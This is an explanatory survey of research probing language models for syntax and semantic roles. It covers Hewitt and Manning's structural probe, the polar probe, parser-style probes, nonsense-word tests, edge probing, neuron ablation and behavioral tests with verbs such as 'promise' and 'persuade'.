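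Punyakanok and colleagues could replace a parser's tree with a correct one because both had the same format. Researchers have no comparable set of correct hidden states for a transformer. To make a transformer treat "keys" as the subject, a researcher has to find out how the model encodes subjects and change only that part of the vector. If the output does not change, the model may not use the information, or the researcher may have changed the wrong thing. Strubell and colleagues avoided this problem by building an attention head for syntax. Some heads in ordinary transformers also match grammatical relations, but nobody designed them to, and other parts of the model may carry the same information.

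A pipeline's designers know which features each step receives, although a step may give a feature little weight or have a substitute for it, as position was for path. In a transformer, a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. Griffiths and Musolesi tested this by switching off neurons that responded mainly to agents. These neurons helped the small models with the task but interfered with it in the large ones, even though roles were easier to decode from the large models.

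## Can a sentence's parse tree be read off a model's vectors?

Most of a sentence's parse tree can be read off a model's vectors, at least in English, though how much depends on the probe as well as the model. A parse tree links all the words of a sentence, so a probe for it needs a different target from a part-of-speech probe, which predicts one label for each word. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) chose tree distance, the number of links on the path from one word to another. In the Universal Dependencies tree of "The keys to the cabinet are rusty," the tree distance between two words is often very different from how far apart they are in the sentence.

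| Pair of words | Links apart in the tree | Positions apart in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| keys, rusty | 1 | 5 |
| keys, cabinet | 1 | 3 |
| cabinet, rusty | 2 | 2 |
| cabinet, are | 3 | 1 |

The seven words form 21 pairs, and the tree links exactly those at tree distance 1. Decoding all the distances from the model's vectors would therefore recover the tree, except for the direction and type of each link.

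### The structural probe

Let $h_i$ be the hidden state of word $i$ at some layer, a vector of $m$ numbers. The structural probe is a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows and $m$ columns, which maps each hidden state to a new vector of $k$ numbers. The squared distance between two mapped words is

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big).$$

To compute it, the probe subtracts one hidden state from the other, multiplies the difference by $B$ and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. Training adjusts $B$ so that this quantity comes close to the tree distance $d_T$ for every pair of words in every training sentence:

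$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s^\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_{T^\ell}(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|.$$

Here $\ell$ numbers the sentences and $|s^\ell|$ is the length of sentence $\ell$. A sentence twice as long has about four times as many pairs, so dividing by the squared length keeps long sentences from dominating.

The map $B$ is included because hidden states carry many kinds of information besides syntax. It can keep the directions that reflect tree distance and discard the rest.

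Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, and left open why. Andy Coenen and colleagues later offered a geometric reason. In the example, "keys" has links to "The," "cabinet" and "rusty," and any two of those three are 2 links apart. With ordinary distances, a point 1 away from each of two points that are 2 apart must lie exactly halfway between them. "Keys" would then lie halfway between "The" and "cabinet" and also halfway between "The" and "rusty," which would put "cabinet" and "rusty" in the same place. Squared distances avoid this problem. If each link is a step of length 1 in its own direction, at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem a path of $d$ links has a squared length of exactly $d$. The example needs six such directions, and a space of 64 dimensions can hold an exact copy of any tree with up to 65 words. An exact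 copy is therefore possible for each sentence separately, and the experiment tests whether a single matrix $B$ comes close for all sentences at once.

To turn predicted distances into a parse, the researchers computed the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find this tree is to start from any word and repeatedly add the unattached word closest to one already attached.

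They trained a second map so that the squared length of a word's mapped vector approximates the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. In the example, "rusty" has depth 0, "keys" and "are" have depth 1, and "to" has depth 3. The deeper word of each link is the dependent, so depth gives the link's direction, which can't be determined from distance alone.

The probe is a strict test of one hypothesis about the vectors, because it has to get the distance right even between words with no direct relation. Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a deep network trained on the same hidden states would almost certainly parse better.

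### What BERT and ELMo scored

They tested BERT and ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from LSTMs, on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank.

| Source of the tree | UUAS (%) | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors, averaged over the sentence with more weight on nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
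| The same vectors, passed through an untrained BiLSTM | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

The untrained BiLSTM is the most informative baseline because its hidden states are as large as ELMo's and also mix information from across the sentence. Its trees were mostly chains of neighboring words with simple deviations. ELMo scored about 17 points higher because of its training. BERT-large scored almost 23 points above the same baseline, but part of that gap could come from its different design, since the paper has no untrained BERT for comparison.

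Although the probe is linear, a square matrix $B$ for BERT-large, whose hidden states have 1,024 numbers, has over a million adjustable weights. But Hewitt and Manning found that accuracy stopped improving once the mapped vectors had 64 or 128 numbers. The part of the space that encodes tree distance is thus a small fraction of the whole, and it was about the same size in all three models.

### How a good score can miss the subject

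The UUAS of 50% for a chain of neighboring words in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" depends on the annotation scheme. The Stanford Dependencies scheme, which Hewitt and Manning used, links "keys" to "to" and "to" to "cabinet," so the same chain would match four of the six links instead of three. This is one reason scores from different treebanks are not comparable.

Now suppose that a probe predicts the following distances and gets all the other links right.

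| Pair | Correct distance | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| keys, cabinet | 1 | 0.9 |
| cabinet, rusty | 2 | 1.2 |
| keys, rusty | 1 | 1.4 |

The minimum spanning tree keeps the two shortest of these three links, so it joins "rusty" to "cabinet" instead of "keys." The tree scores 5/6, or 83%, about the same as BERT-large's average. But it has the wrong subject, and a program that used it to choose the verb would write "is." Hewitt and Manning pointed out that tree distance could explain how a model gets agreement right, since the verb is closer to its subject in the tree than to any distracting noun. An average over all links does not show whether this holds in the sentences where it matters, because easy links such as "the" to "cabinet" far outnumber the hard ones.

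### Adding direction and relation type

The distance probe cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat," because the distance from the verb to each noun is the same in both. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that direction encodes the missing information. Their polar probe is also a single matrix $B$. The distance between two mapped words still shows whether they are linked, and the direction from one to the other shows which relation links them.

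For a link between words $i$ and $j$, let $s = h_i - h_j$, and let $t(s)$ be its relation. Besides the distance loss $\mathcal{L}_S$, training minimizes an angular loss over pairs of links,

$$\mathcal{L}_A \propto \sum_{s,\,s'} \Big( \cos(Bs, Bs') - \mathbb{1}[t(s) = t(s')] \Big)^2,$$

where the last term is 1 if the two links have the same relation and 0 otherwise. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles. All subject links should thus point one way, and all object links another way, perpendicular to it. The full objective is $\mathcal{L}_S + \lambda \mathcal{L}_A$, with $\lambda = 10$.

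After training, the researchers average the mapped links of each relation to get a prototype direction. To label the link between "keys" and "rusty," the probe finds the prototype most nearly parallel to that link, ideally the one for subjects. It then identifies which word is the head by whether the link points the same way as the prototype or the opposite way.

The team trained the probe on English web text annotated with Universal Dependencies, using hidden states from BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They measured how often two links with the same relation pointed in more similar directions than two links with different relations, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

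| Vectors | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Polar probe on an untrained model | 50 |
| Structural probe | 74 |
| Hidden states with no probe | 80 |
| Polar probe | 95 |

The untrained model is a weak baseline because even its word vectors are random. Raw hidden states, which score 80%, are a better one. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that words with the same part of speech cluster together, so the difference between a noun's vector and a verb's already reveals much about their relation. Measured against raw hidden states, the polar probe's gain is closer to 15 points than to 45.

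All three models did best at layer 16, where the labeled attachment score was 70.2 for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama-2-7B and 60.6 for Mistral-7B. BERT has an advantage in such comparisons because it has access to later words. The polar probe only matched the structural probe's UUAS, so learning the relation types did not help it find more links. The polar probe worked best with 128 dimensions.

*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same geometry to structures that texts describe, such as family trees and metro maps. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances peaked at about 0.8 in the middle layers, and was close to zero in an untrained version.

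### The same matrix, trained as a parser

The structural probe's training method was new, and ordinary parsers do not use it. Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked whether this mattered. They kept the matrix $B$ and its distance function and changed only the loss, replacing it with a standard one for parsers, the structured perceptron:

$$\sum_{(i,j) \in t} d_B(w_i, w_j) \; - \; \min_{t'} \sum_{(i,j) \in t'} d_B(w_i, w_j).$$

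The first sum is the total predicted length of the correct tree $t$, and the second is that of the shortest tree the current distances allow. With the invented distances above, the two trees differ in only one link, so the loss is $1.4 - 1.2 = 0.2$. Training shortens the distance from "keys" to "rusty" and lengthens the one from "cabinet" to "rusty." The loss is zero once the correct tree is the shortest, even if the distances are far from 1 and 2. The structural probe's loss instead includes all 21 word pairs, 15 of which are not links.

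They compared the two on the last layer of a multilingual version of BERT, in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe scored higher in all nine on a second measure from Hewitt and Manning's paper, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. When the researchers converted each set of predicted distances into a tree and measured distances along that tree, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006. The parser mostly separated near words from far ones, which is enough for building a tree but not for ranking all the distances.

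Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS, because it is well understood and nobody has shown why the correlation should matter more. A critic could answer that the two losses test different hypotheses, and that Hewitt and Manning were interested in the geometry rather than the best possible parse. But many readers treat UUAS as a measure of how much syntax a model contains. In English, UUAS rose by 11 points with the same model and probe size, about twice the 5.5-point gap between ELMo and BERT-large in Hewitt and Manning's experiment. A difference between two models is therefore meaningful only if the same probe, treebank and training method produced both scores. Both methods also raise the question of selectivity, or how much of the score comes from what the probe itself can learn.

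### Nonsense words

Ordinary sentences contain non-syntactic clues to their structure. Anyone who sees the words "dog," "bone" and "ate" can guess the subject and the object from their meanings. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tried to remove such clues by replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a treebank's test sentences with invented words that had the right grammatical form. "I enjoyed your presentations very much" became "I povicated your briticists very much." The tree, the word endings and function words such as "your" stay the same. They trained the structural probe and the parser-style probe on vectors for normal sentences from BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and GPT-2, then tested them on the nonsense sentences.

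The parser-style probe lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points higher than a probe on fixed word vectors with added position information. The structural probe, scored by rank correlation, kept much less of an advantage. BERT's lead over a baseline that always gives the most common links for a sentence of that length fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 achieved by linking every word to the next.

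The drop shows that the probes had relied partly on word meaning. It does not show how much syntax the models encode, and Maudslay and Cotterell do not claim that it does. Training on normal sentences does nothing to stop a probe from using meaning, even if a purely syntactic signal is also available. Invented words are also split into unusual sequences of word pieces, which could make a model's hidden states less reliable for reasons unrelated to meaning. It would be better to train the probes on nonsense as well as test them on it, but Maudslay and Cotterell did not have enough invented words.

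They also object that undirected, unlabeled trees leave out much of syntax. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, and some are much more common than others, so a probe can do fairly well by guessing likely shapes. Adding directions and 36 relation types raises the number of possible trees to more than a billion. This is an argument for probes like the polar probe, which have to predict both direction and relation type.

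### Distance, depth and distracting nouns

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined which links probes get wrong. They tested the structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. On natural sentences, accuracy fell as linked words got farther apart in the sentence and as their link got deeper in the tree. At depth 10, the probes were no better than the raw hidden states. Word predictability had almost no effect, for either the head or the dependent.

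In natural text, long links tend to differ from short ones in other ways, so the researchers generated 80,000 sentences to separate the factors. In all of these tests, they scored the link between a subject and its verb.

| Type of sentence | Example | What it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs as filler | The mouse quickly and silently moves | Distance, with no extra noun |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Distance and distracting nouns |
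| Center embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Depth, with inner pairs closer together |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Depth, at constant distance |

When filler put the subject and verb three words apart, accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower than when they were adjacent, even though no other noun competed for the verb. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance than the structural probe's. In the center-embedded example, the innermost subject, "fox," is next to its verb, while "mouse" is nine positions from "moves." Probes were more accurate on the inner pairs despite their greater depth, so distance matters more than depth. In the right-branching sentences, where distance stays constant, accuracy fell with depth but recovered somewhat for the last clause.

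A distracting noun in a single prepositional phrase was enough to make the polar probe usually produce a wrong parse, often one that linked the verb to both nouns. Diego-Simón and colleagues give "The keys to the cabinet are big" as an example, so probes do make the error shown in the invented distances above. Probes did worse when the nearby noun had the same number as the subject, as in "The mouse by the cat moves," and worse still when the verb was ungrammatical. The failure was milder in BERT-large.

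These results do not show whether the errors come from the models or the probes. The training treebank consists largely of links between adjacent words, which biases any probe trained on it toward short links. The models might also encode trees in a way that no linear map can fully recover, or encode long links poorly. The probe seems at least partly responsible, because it makes more mistakes when a nearby noun has the same number as the subject, while earlier studies found that language models become more confident about the correct verb form in that condition. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found across 32 models that structural-probe accuracy does not predict how well a model handles minimal pairs.

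The probes still recovered far more links than a baseline based on word positions, so they measure more than word order, although word order strongly affects their mistakes. They also recovered more links than the raw hidden states in most conditions. The exceptions included the deepest links in natural sentences and the innermost pair in center-embedded ones, where the two words are adjacent and even the raw hidden states do well.

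### Differences between grammatical relations

A single UUAS also averages over large differences between relations. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored 42 relations separately in five models, including BERT-base and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Probes did best on nearly fixed expressions, such as the parts of a multiword preposition or the "was" of a passive verb. They did worst on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven." Frequency did not explain the gap, since adverbial clauses like this one are about as common in the treebank as passive auxiliaries.

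Distance again explained much of the variation in accuracy between relations, but the researchers also found that accuracy was lower for relations with more varied heads. They measured variety by entropy, adjusted so that words with similar vectors count as less varied. A relation scores high if it can attach to many unrelated words. Together with the average distance and its spread, this measure accounted for 74% of the variation between relations in BERT-base. The variety of dependents had no comparable effect.

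Vigneaux and colleagues interpret this as a limit on abstraction. A grammatical rule is useful because it applies equally to very different words, so a model that had fully abstracted a relation should represent it equally well whatever its head. This inference is reasonable if the probe is neutral, but a relation whose heads are scattered through the space is also harder to fit with a single linear map, so the limit could be in the probe rather than the model. The team trained only one probe per position in each model and notes that nobody has yet shown that models use the structure these probes detect.

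### Structure that dependency trees leave out

Dependency trees also miss distinctions that many linguists consider essential. "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him" have the same dependency tree, but generative syntax, the tradition that began with Noam Chomsky, gives them different structures. "They" is the subject of "wanted" because it refers to whoever does the wanting, and "annoy" has a second, unpronounced subject. With "seemed," the only subject is "they," which starts out with "annoy" and moves to the front. On the usual analysis, "wanted" also takes a larger clause than "seemed," with an extra layer of structure between "they" and "annoy."

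A probe cannot easily learn such trees because they contain silent elements, for which a language model has no hidden states. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, got around this by training structural probes on ordinary dependency trees and applying them to 33,120 sentences of these two types. If the hidden states encode only what dependency trees contain, the predicted distances should be the same for both types. If they reflect the larger clause, distances that cross into it should be longer after verbs such as "wanted." She averaged over eight models, from BERT and GPT-2 to two small Qwen2.5 models.

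| Pair of words | Correct tree distance | Predicted, "wanted" type | Predicted, "seemed" type |
|---|---|---|---|
| they, annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| they, to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| they, him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy, him (control) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The first three differences are statistically significant and go in the predicted direction. The control pair lies inside the smaller clause, where the two analyses agree, and its distance did not change. So the probe was not predicting longer distances throughout sentences with "wanted."

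The theory places "to" inside the larger clause along with "annoy," but when each model was analyzed separately, the result for "to" was significant in only two of the eight. Kennedy suspects that a word with so little meaning encodes structure differently. The two groups of verbs also differ in meaning, because "want" assigns a role to its subject and "seem" does not. Kennedy argues that syntax and meaning are too closely connected to separate completely, but the difference in meaning could still produce the same distances without any extra layer in a tree.

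Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, addressed some of these objections with a prediction that is less likely to hold by chance. They tested 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on sets of three questions. They measured the probe distance between the subject and verb of the embedded clause, which are one link apart in all three questions.

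| Question | Positions apart | Distance compared with the first question |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see *him eat*? | 1 | Baseline |
| What did she expect *him* to *eat*? | 2 | Longer in all 13 models |
| What did she think *he ate*? | 1 | Shorter in all 13 models |

Both effects appeared in most of each model's layers. The word "to" could explain the longer distance in the second question, but nothing about word positions explains the shorter distance in the third. More structure doesn't always mean more distance either, since the third question has the most structure.

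Chen and Chin offer one possible account of the pattern, based on phases, the stages in which a sentence is built according to Chomsky's later theory. Once a phase is complete, most of its contents are closed to further operations. Both "expect him to eat" and "think he ate" have a phase boundary between the embedded subject and verb, which should increase the distance between the two words' vectors. But "he ate" is also a complete clause that forms a phase around both words, which should reduce the distance. The theory makes no claims about distances between vectors, so to get the observed pattern, Chen and Chin have to assume that words in the same phase have more similar vectors, and that in "he ate" this effect is stronger than the effect of the boundary.

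Two simpler explanations are verb meaning and agreement, since only "he ate" pairs a subject pronoun with a past-tense verb. To test verb meaning, Chen and Chin used "expect" in both types of clause, comparing "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?" The distance was longer in the second question in all 13 models, but "to" alone could produce that difference. The distance in "expect he ate" was shorter than the baseline in some models and longer in others, so the control did not reproduce the most surprising part of the result.

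Their strongest evidence comes from an intervention in which they ran a model on one question but replaced the hidden state of its main verb, in an early layer, with the one from a matching question of the other type. The model might process "What did she expect him to eat?" with the hidden state of "think" in place of that of "expect." The input words stayed the same, including "to" and the form of the pronoun. If the vectors reflect phases, this swap should bring "him" and "eat" closer together and move "what" and "him" farther apart, and the reverse swap should do the opposite. All four changes occurred in 8 of the 13 models. Swapping verbs of the same type usually had a much smaller effect. In two of the other five models, the distance between "what" and the embedded subject changed in the wrong direction under both swaps. In the remaining three, the distance between the embedded subject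 and verb did so under one swap.

The intervention rules out the wording of the embedded clause as the cause of these changes. It does not isolate phases as the cause, because the hidden state of "think" also encodes the verb's meaning and the kind of clause that usually follows it. The probes recovered only 56% to 67% of links in ordinary sentences, though this matters less for comparisons made with the same probe. After each swap, Chen and Chin measured a probe distance, not the model's next word. Their experiment shows that the main verb's hidden state affects how the model represents the clause after it, but leaves open whether the model's behavior depends on that structure.

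## Do models encode who did what to whom?

Language models at least partly encode who did what to whom, but many tests cannot separate semantic roles from the clues that usually accompany them. One clue is word order, since the agent usually comes before the verb in English. Another is which participants typically fill each role, since dogs bite children more often than the reverse.

| Sentence | Agent | Is the first noun the agent? | Is the typical biter the agent? |
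|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the child | dog | Yes | Yes |
| The child bit the dog | child | Yes | No |
| The child was bitten by the dog | dog | No | Yes |
| The dog was bitten by the child | child | No | No |

Both clues fail only in the last sentence, and such sentences are rare in ordinary text. A model could therefore get most roles right without representing roles as such.

### How edge probing works

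In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) introduced edge probing, which uses one type of probe to test many kinds of sentence structure. They treated each structure as a set of labeled links, or edges, between stretches of text called spans. In "John was pushed by Mary," one edge connects the predicate "pushed" to "John" and is labeled with the patient role.

The researchers tell the probe where the two spans are, and the probe has to predict the label. It first combines the hidden states $h_k$ within each span into a single vector,

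$$r = \sum_{k \in \text{span}} a_k\, P h_k,$$

where $P$ is a learned matrix and the learned weights $a_k$ determine how much each word contributes. It then joins the two span vectors end to end and passes them through a small network with one hidden layer, which gives a separate probability for every possible role.

An edge probe receives only the vectors for the two spans, "pushed" and "John." A probe with access to the whole sentence could learn to look for "was" and "by," which show that John is the patient. "Pushed" has the same form in active and passive sentences, so the edge probe can label John correctly only if the model has carried information from the rest of the sentence into those two vectors. In GPT, this information has to be in the vector for "pushed," because "John" comes first.

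The same format also works for part-of-speech tagging and entity labeling, which use one span, and for dependency labeling and coreference, which use two. The correct spans are always provided, so the scores are not comparable with those of a complete role labeler, which also has to find the phrases.

### What context adds to the words

Tenney and colleagues compared each model with a probe trained on the model's fixed word vectors, which contain no information about the sentence. The table gives F1 for BERT-large, using a learned mixture of its layers, and the corresponding gain for ELMo.

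| Task | Words alone | BERT-large | Gain | Gain for ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase labels | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| Dependency relations | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| Core roles, such as agent and patient | 76.3 | 94.6 | 18.3 | 19.0 |
| Other roles, such as purpose and cause | 76.9 | 86.9 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

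Context helped most with syntax and with core roles, which are closely tied to syntax. It helped less with roles such as purpose, and least with proto-roles, which describe finer aspects of meaning. The higher starting scores on proto-roles do not fully explain their smaller gains. For BERT-large, context closed 77% of the gap to a perfect score on core roles and on dependency relations, but only 30% and 14% on the two proto-role datasets.

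Two more baselines tested where ELMo's gains came from. The first, a version of ELMo with random weights above its word vectors, also beat the word-only probe, but learned weights accounted for over 70% of the total improvement. The second gave a probe the fixed vectors of the two words on each side of every word. Averaged over all tasks, this closed 79% of the gap between words alone and the full model, and on core roles it achieved 80% to 90% of ELMo's performance. Nearby words such as "was" and "by" are thus enough to identify most core roles. Similarly, in Gildea and Jurafsky's labeler, knowing whether a phrase came before or after the verb worked as well as the parse tree.

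Probes can clearly decode core roles from these models. But in ordinary text, a probe can predict most of these roles from syntax, so a score of 94.6 does not show that BERT represents the agent as anything more than the subject of an active verb.

### Roles as bundles of properties

Proto-roles come from the linguist David Dowty, who argued in 1991 that "agent" and "patient" are not sharply defined categories. In his account, a typical agent acts on purpose, is sentient, causes the event and moves. A typical patient changes state or is affected by what happens. Participants can have some of these properties without the others. In "The boy threw a rock," the boy is sentient, acts on purpose and causes the event, while the rock changes location.

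In proto-role labeling, annotators judge each property of a participant separately. In the first of Tenney and colleagues' two datasets, a single annotator rated 9,738 participants from newspaper sentences on 16 properties. In the second, two annotators rated each item on 14 properties, and their ratings correlated at 0.617. This disagreement limits how high any probe can score. Context may also add little because the noun itself settles some properties. A boy, for example, is sentient whatever the rest of the sentence says.

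In *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025) asked language models about these properties directly. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 81.1 on the first dataset when the researchers left out properties that annotators had marked as inapplicable. Its answers also fit Dowty's theory. It gave the agent-like role to 90.5% of the participants it judged to have caused the event, and the patient-like role to 70.8% of those it judged to have changed state. However, the model judged properties and assigned roles in the same response, so one answer could have influenced the other. Telling GPT-4o about the properties often lowered its accuracy in assigning roles.

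### Four models trained for the purpose

Tenney and colleagues tested finished models of different designs, trained on different data. The four small models that Griffiths and Musolesi trained share one design and the same 103 million tokens of text, so that only the size varies. For each question about a role, the model received the question followed by the sentence. Two learned vectors, $w_{\text{start}}$ and $w_{\text{end}}$, then scored every token as the possible start or end of the answer:

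$$s_i = h_i \cdot w_{\text{start}}, \qquad e_i = h_i \cdot w_{\text{end}}.$$

F1 here measures the overlap between the predicted words and the correct answer. The table gives F1 for the untrained, frozen and fully fine-tuned versions of each model.

| Transformer parameters | Untrained | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
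| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

The emergence score is the share of the possible improvement that is already available from pre-training:

$$E = \frac{F1_{\text{frozen}} - F1_{\text{untrained}}}{F1_{\text{full}} - F1_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

A score of 1 would mean that the frozen model does as well as the fine-tuned one, and a score of 0 that it does no better than an untrained one. The largest model scores 18.6/39.7, or 0.47. The frozen models improve with size, but the score falls because fine-tuning adds even more. Between the smallest and largest models, the gain from pre-training grew from about 12 points to 19, while the further gain from fine-tuning grew from about 8 to 21. A falling score therefore does not mean that larger models contain less role information.

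The "frozen" models still had trainable token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Griffiths and Musolesi allowed this because a marker separated the question from the sentence, and the models had not been trained on that use of it. But this also let training adapt the vectors of ordinary words to the task. Griffiths and Musolesi argue that this cannot account for role understanding on its own, because "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" contain the same token embeddings. That is true of such pairs, but many questions can be answered without working out roles. If a sentence mentions one person and one place, a model can answer "who" and "where" by telling which word names a person and which names a place.

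As a first check, they probed each layer's unchanged hidden states, which gave the low F1 of 10% to 26%. When they repeated these probes at many points during pre-training, the transformer layers scored roughly 10 points above the token embeddings, so the layers did add information. As a second check, they repeated the main experiment with every token vector fixed except the separator's.

| Transformer parameters | Untrained | Pre-trained | Difference |
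|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.4 | 23.9 | −0.5 (not significant) |
| 3.2 million | 27.4 | 27.9 | +0.5 (not significant) |
| 18.9 million | 27.8 | 30.5 | +2.7 |
| 56.7 million | 28.0 | 31.6 | +3.6 |

The largest model's advantage over its untrained version shrank from 18.6 points to 3.6. Griffiths and Musolesi suspect that a single trainable token is too limited for the smallest models to learn the task. Even so, much of the original gain depended on adapting the word vectors, and the stricter result is the better estimate of what the pre-trained layers provide by themselves.

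### Switching off the agent neurons

To test whether the models use this information, Griffiths and Musolesi looked for up to 20 neurons per layer whose activity differed between roles. They set the weights of these neurons to zero and measured F1 on questions about the matching role. In their own models, they zeroed the weights before fine-tuning, which tested whether the model needed the neurons to learn the task. In GPT-2 and Pythia, they trained the answer layer first and then zeroed the weights.

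| Model | Change on agents without agent neurons (points) | Change on times without time neurons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Own model, 0.4 million | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Own model, 3.2 million | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| Own model, 18.9 million | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| Own model, 56.7 million | +14.4 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Pythia, 70 million | −8.3 | Not given |
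| Pythia, 160 million | −1.5 | Not given |
| Pythia, 410 million | +0.5 | −1.2 |

Removing random neurons from GPT-2 and Pythia changed F1 by less than half a point, so the large drops after removing agent neurons from their smaller versions are good evidence that those models use these neurons. The effect shrinks as models get larger in all three families. The 14.4-point gain in F1 on agents, from 9.6% to 24.0%, is much less certain because it comes from a single training run and neither GPT-2 nor Pythia shows anything similar.

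Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that larger models represent roles in a more distributed way, with redundant or interfering neurons. Their search may instead be worse at finding the relevant neurons in larger models. They also removed whole attention and feed-forward layers one at a time. In the smallest model, about 2 of 4 components accounted for 80% of the total effect on agents, and in the largest, about 7 of 16 did. The number of components rose while their share of the total fell from 58% to 46%, so whether roles become "more distributed" depends on which of these measures one uses.

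These results are weak evidence about current language models. The largest model trained for the study had 57 million transformer parameters. It was trained on less than a tenth of the text usually recommended for its size and was still improving when training stopped. The largest model in the replications had 410 million parameters. A separate limitation is that the role labels for the neuron tests came from an automatic labeler rather than human annotators.

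### Vases, authors and agents

Behavioral studies from 2022 and 2023 used sentences designed to separate semantic roles from grammatical positions. In "This author writes easily," the author does the writing, but in "This passage writes easily," the passage is what gets written. The syntax is the same, so only the meaning of the noun shows whether the subject is an agent or a patient.

Tjuatja, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"*, built 820 such sentences from 23 verbs and 233 nouns. They gave each model four solved examples and asked whether the noun was an agent or a patient. More than half of the models, which came from the BLOOM, GPT-2 and GPT-3 families, scored below the 58.2% that always answering "patient" would achieve. The best model, a late version of GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), was about 91% accurate, with 78 errors under one ordering of the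 examples and 70 under another. Nearly all its errors were in labeling patients as agents. Almost half involved vehicles, as in "This car drives nicely," where a reader might also think of the car as driving itself.

A second test required models to ignore a noun's typical role when the grammar assigned it a different one. In "Something writes this author easily," for example, the author is the patient, however odd that is. A model that relied on typical roles would fail on such sentences, but text-davinci-003 was right on 99% of sentences with the noun as object and 99% of those with the noun as subject. It was the only model significantly above chance on both tests. So by 2022 at least one language model could use a noun's meaning when the grammar left its role open and ignore that meaning when the grammar determined the role. However, all the sentences in the second test were active, so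 a model could also have answered correctly by labeling every subject "agent" and every object "patient."

### Promising and persuading

Verbs such as "promise" and "persuade" also separate roles from word order. Joe makes the call in "Cole persuaded Joe to call," but Cole makes it in "Cole promised Joe to call," even though the word order is identical and "call" has no subject of its own. Children between 5 and 10 often get "promise" wrong and think Joe is the caller. They may be choosing the nearest noun or the patient of the main verb, and passive sentences distinguish these two explanations.

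| Sentence | Who calls? | First name | Nearest name | Patient of main verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cole promised Joe to call | Cole | Cole | Joe | Joe |
| Cole told Joe to call | Joe | Cole | Joe | Joe |
| Joe was told by Cole to call | Joe | Joe | Cole | Joe |

In *The Curious Case of Control*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) asked language models who did the calling in sentences like these. They expected the models to make the same mistake as children, because sentences of the "told" type were about 50 times as common as the "promise" type in a sample of web text. Instead, the models fell into three groups:

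- The GPT-Neo models and Jurassic Jumbo did best on "promise" and on passives, as if they chose the first name.
- T5 and T0 did better with "told," both active and passive, than with "promise." This matches choosing the patient, which is also the better account of the children's errors.
- GPT-3 and Jurassic Large did well on both kinds of active sentence but worse on passives.

The researchers then added solved questions about the main verb, such as who told someone to call. In the first group, accuracy rose on active "told" sentences but fell on passives and generally fell on "promise" sentences. This would be expected if the examples weakened a tendency to choose the first name. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 78% to 99% on active "told" sentences but fell to zero on passives because the model produced no usable answer.

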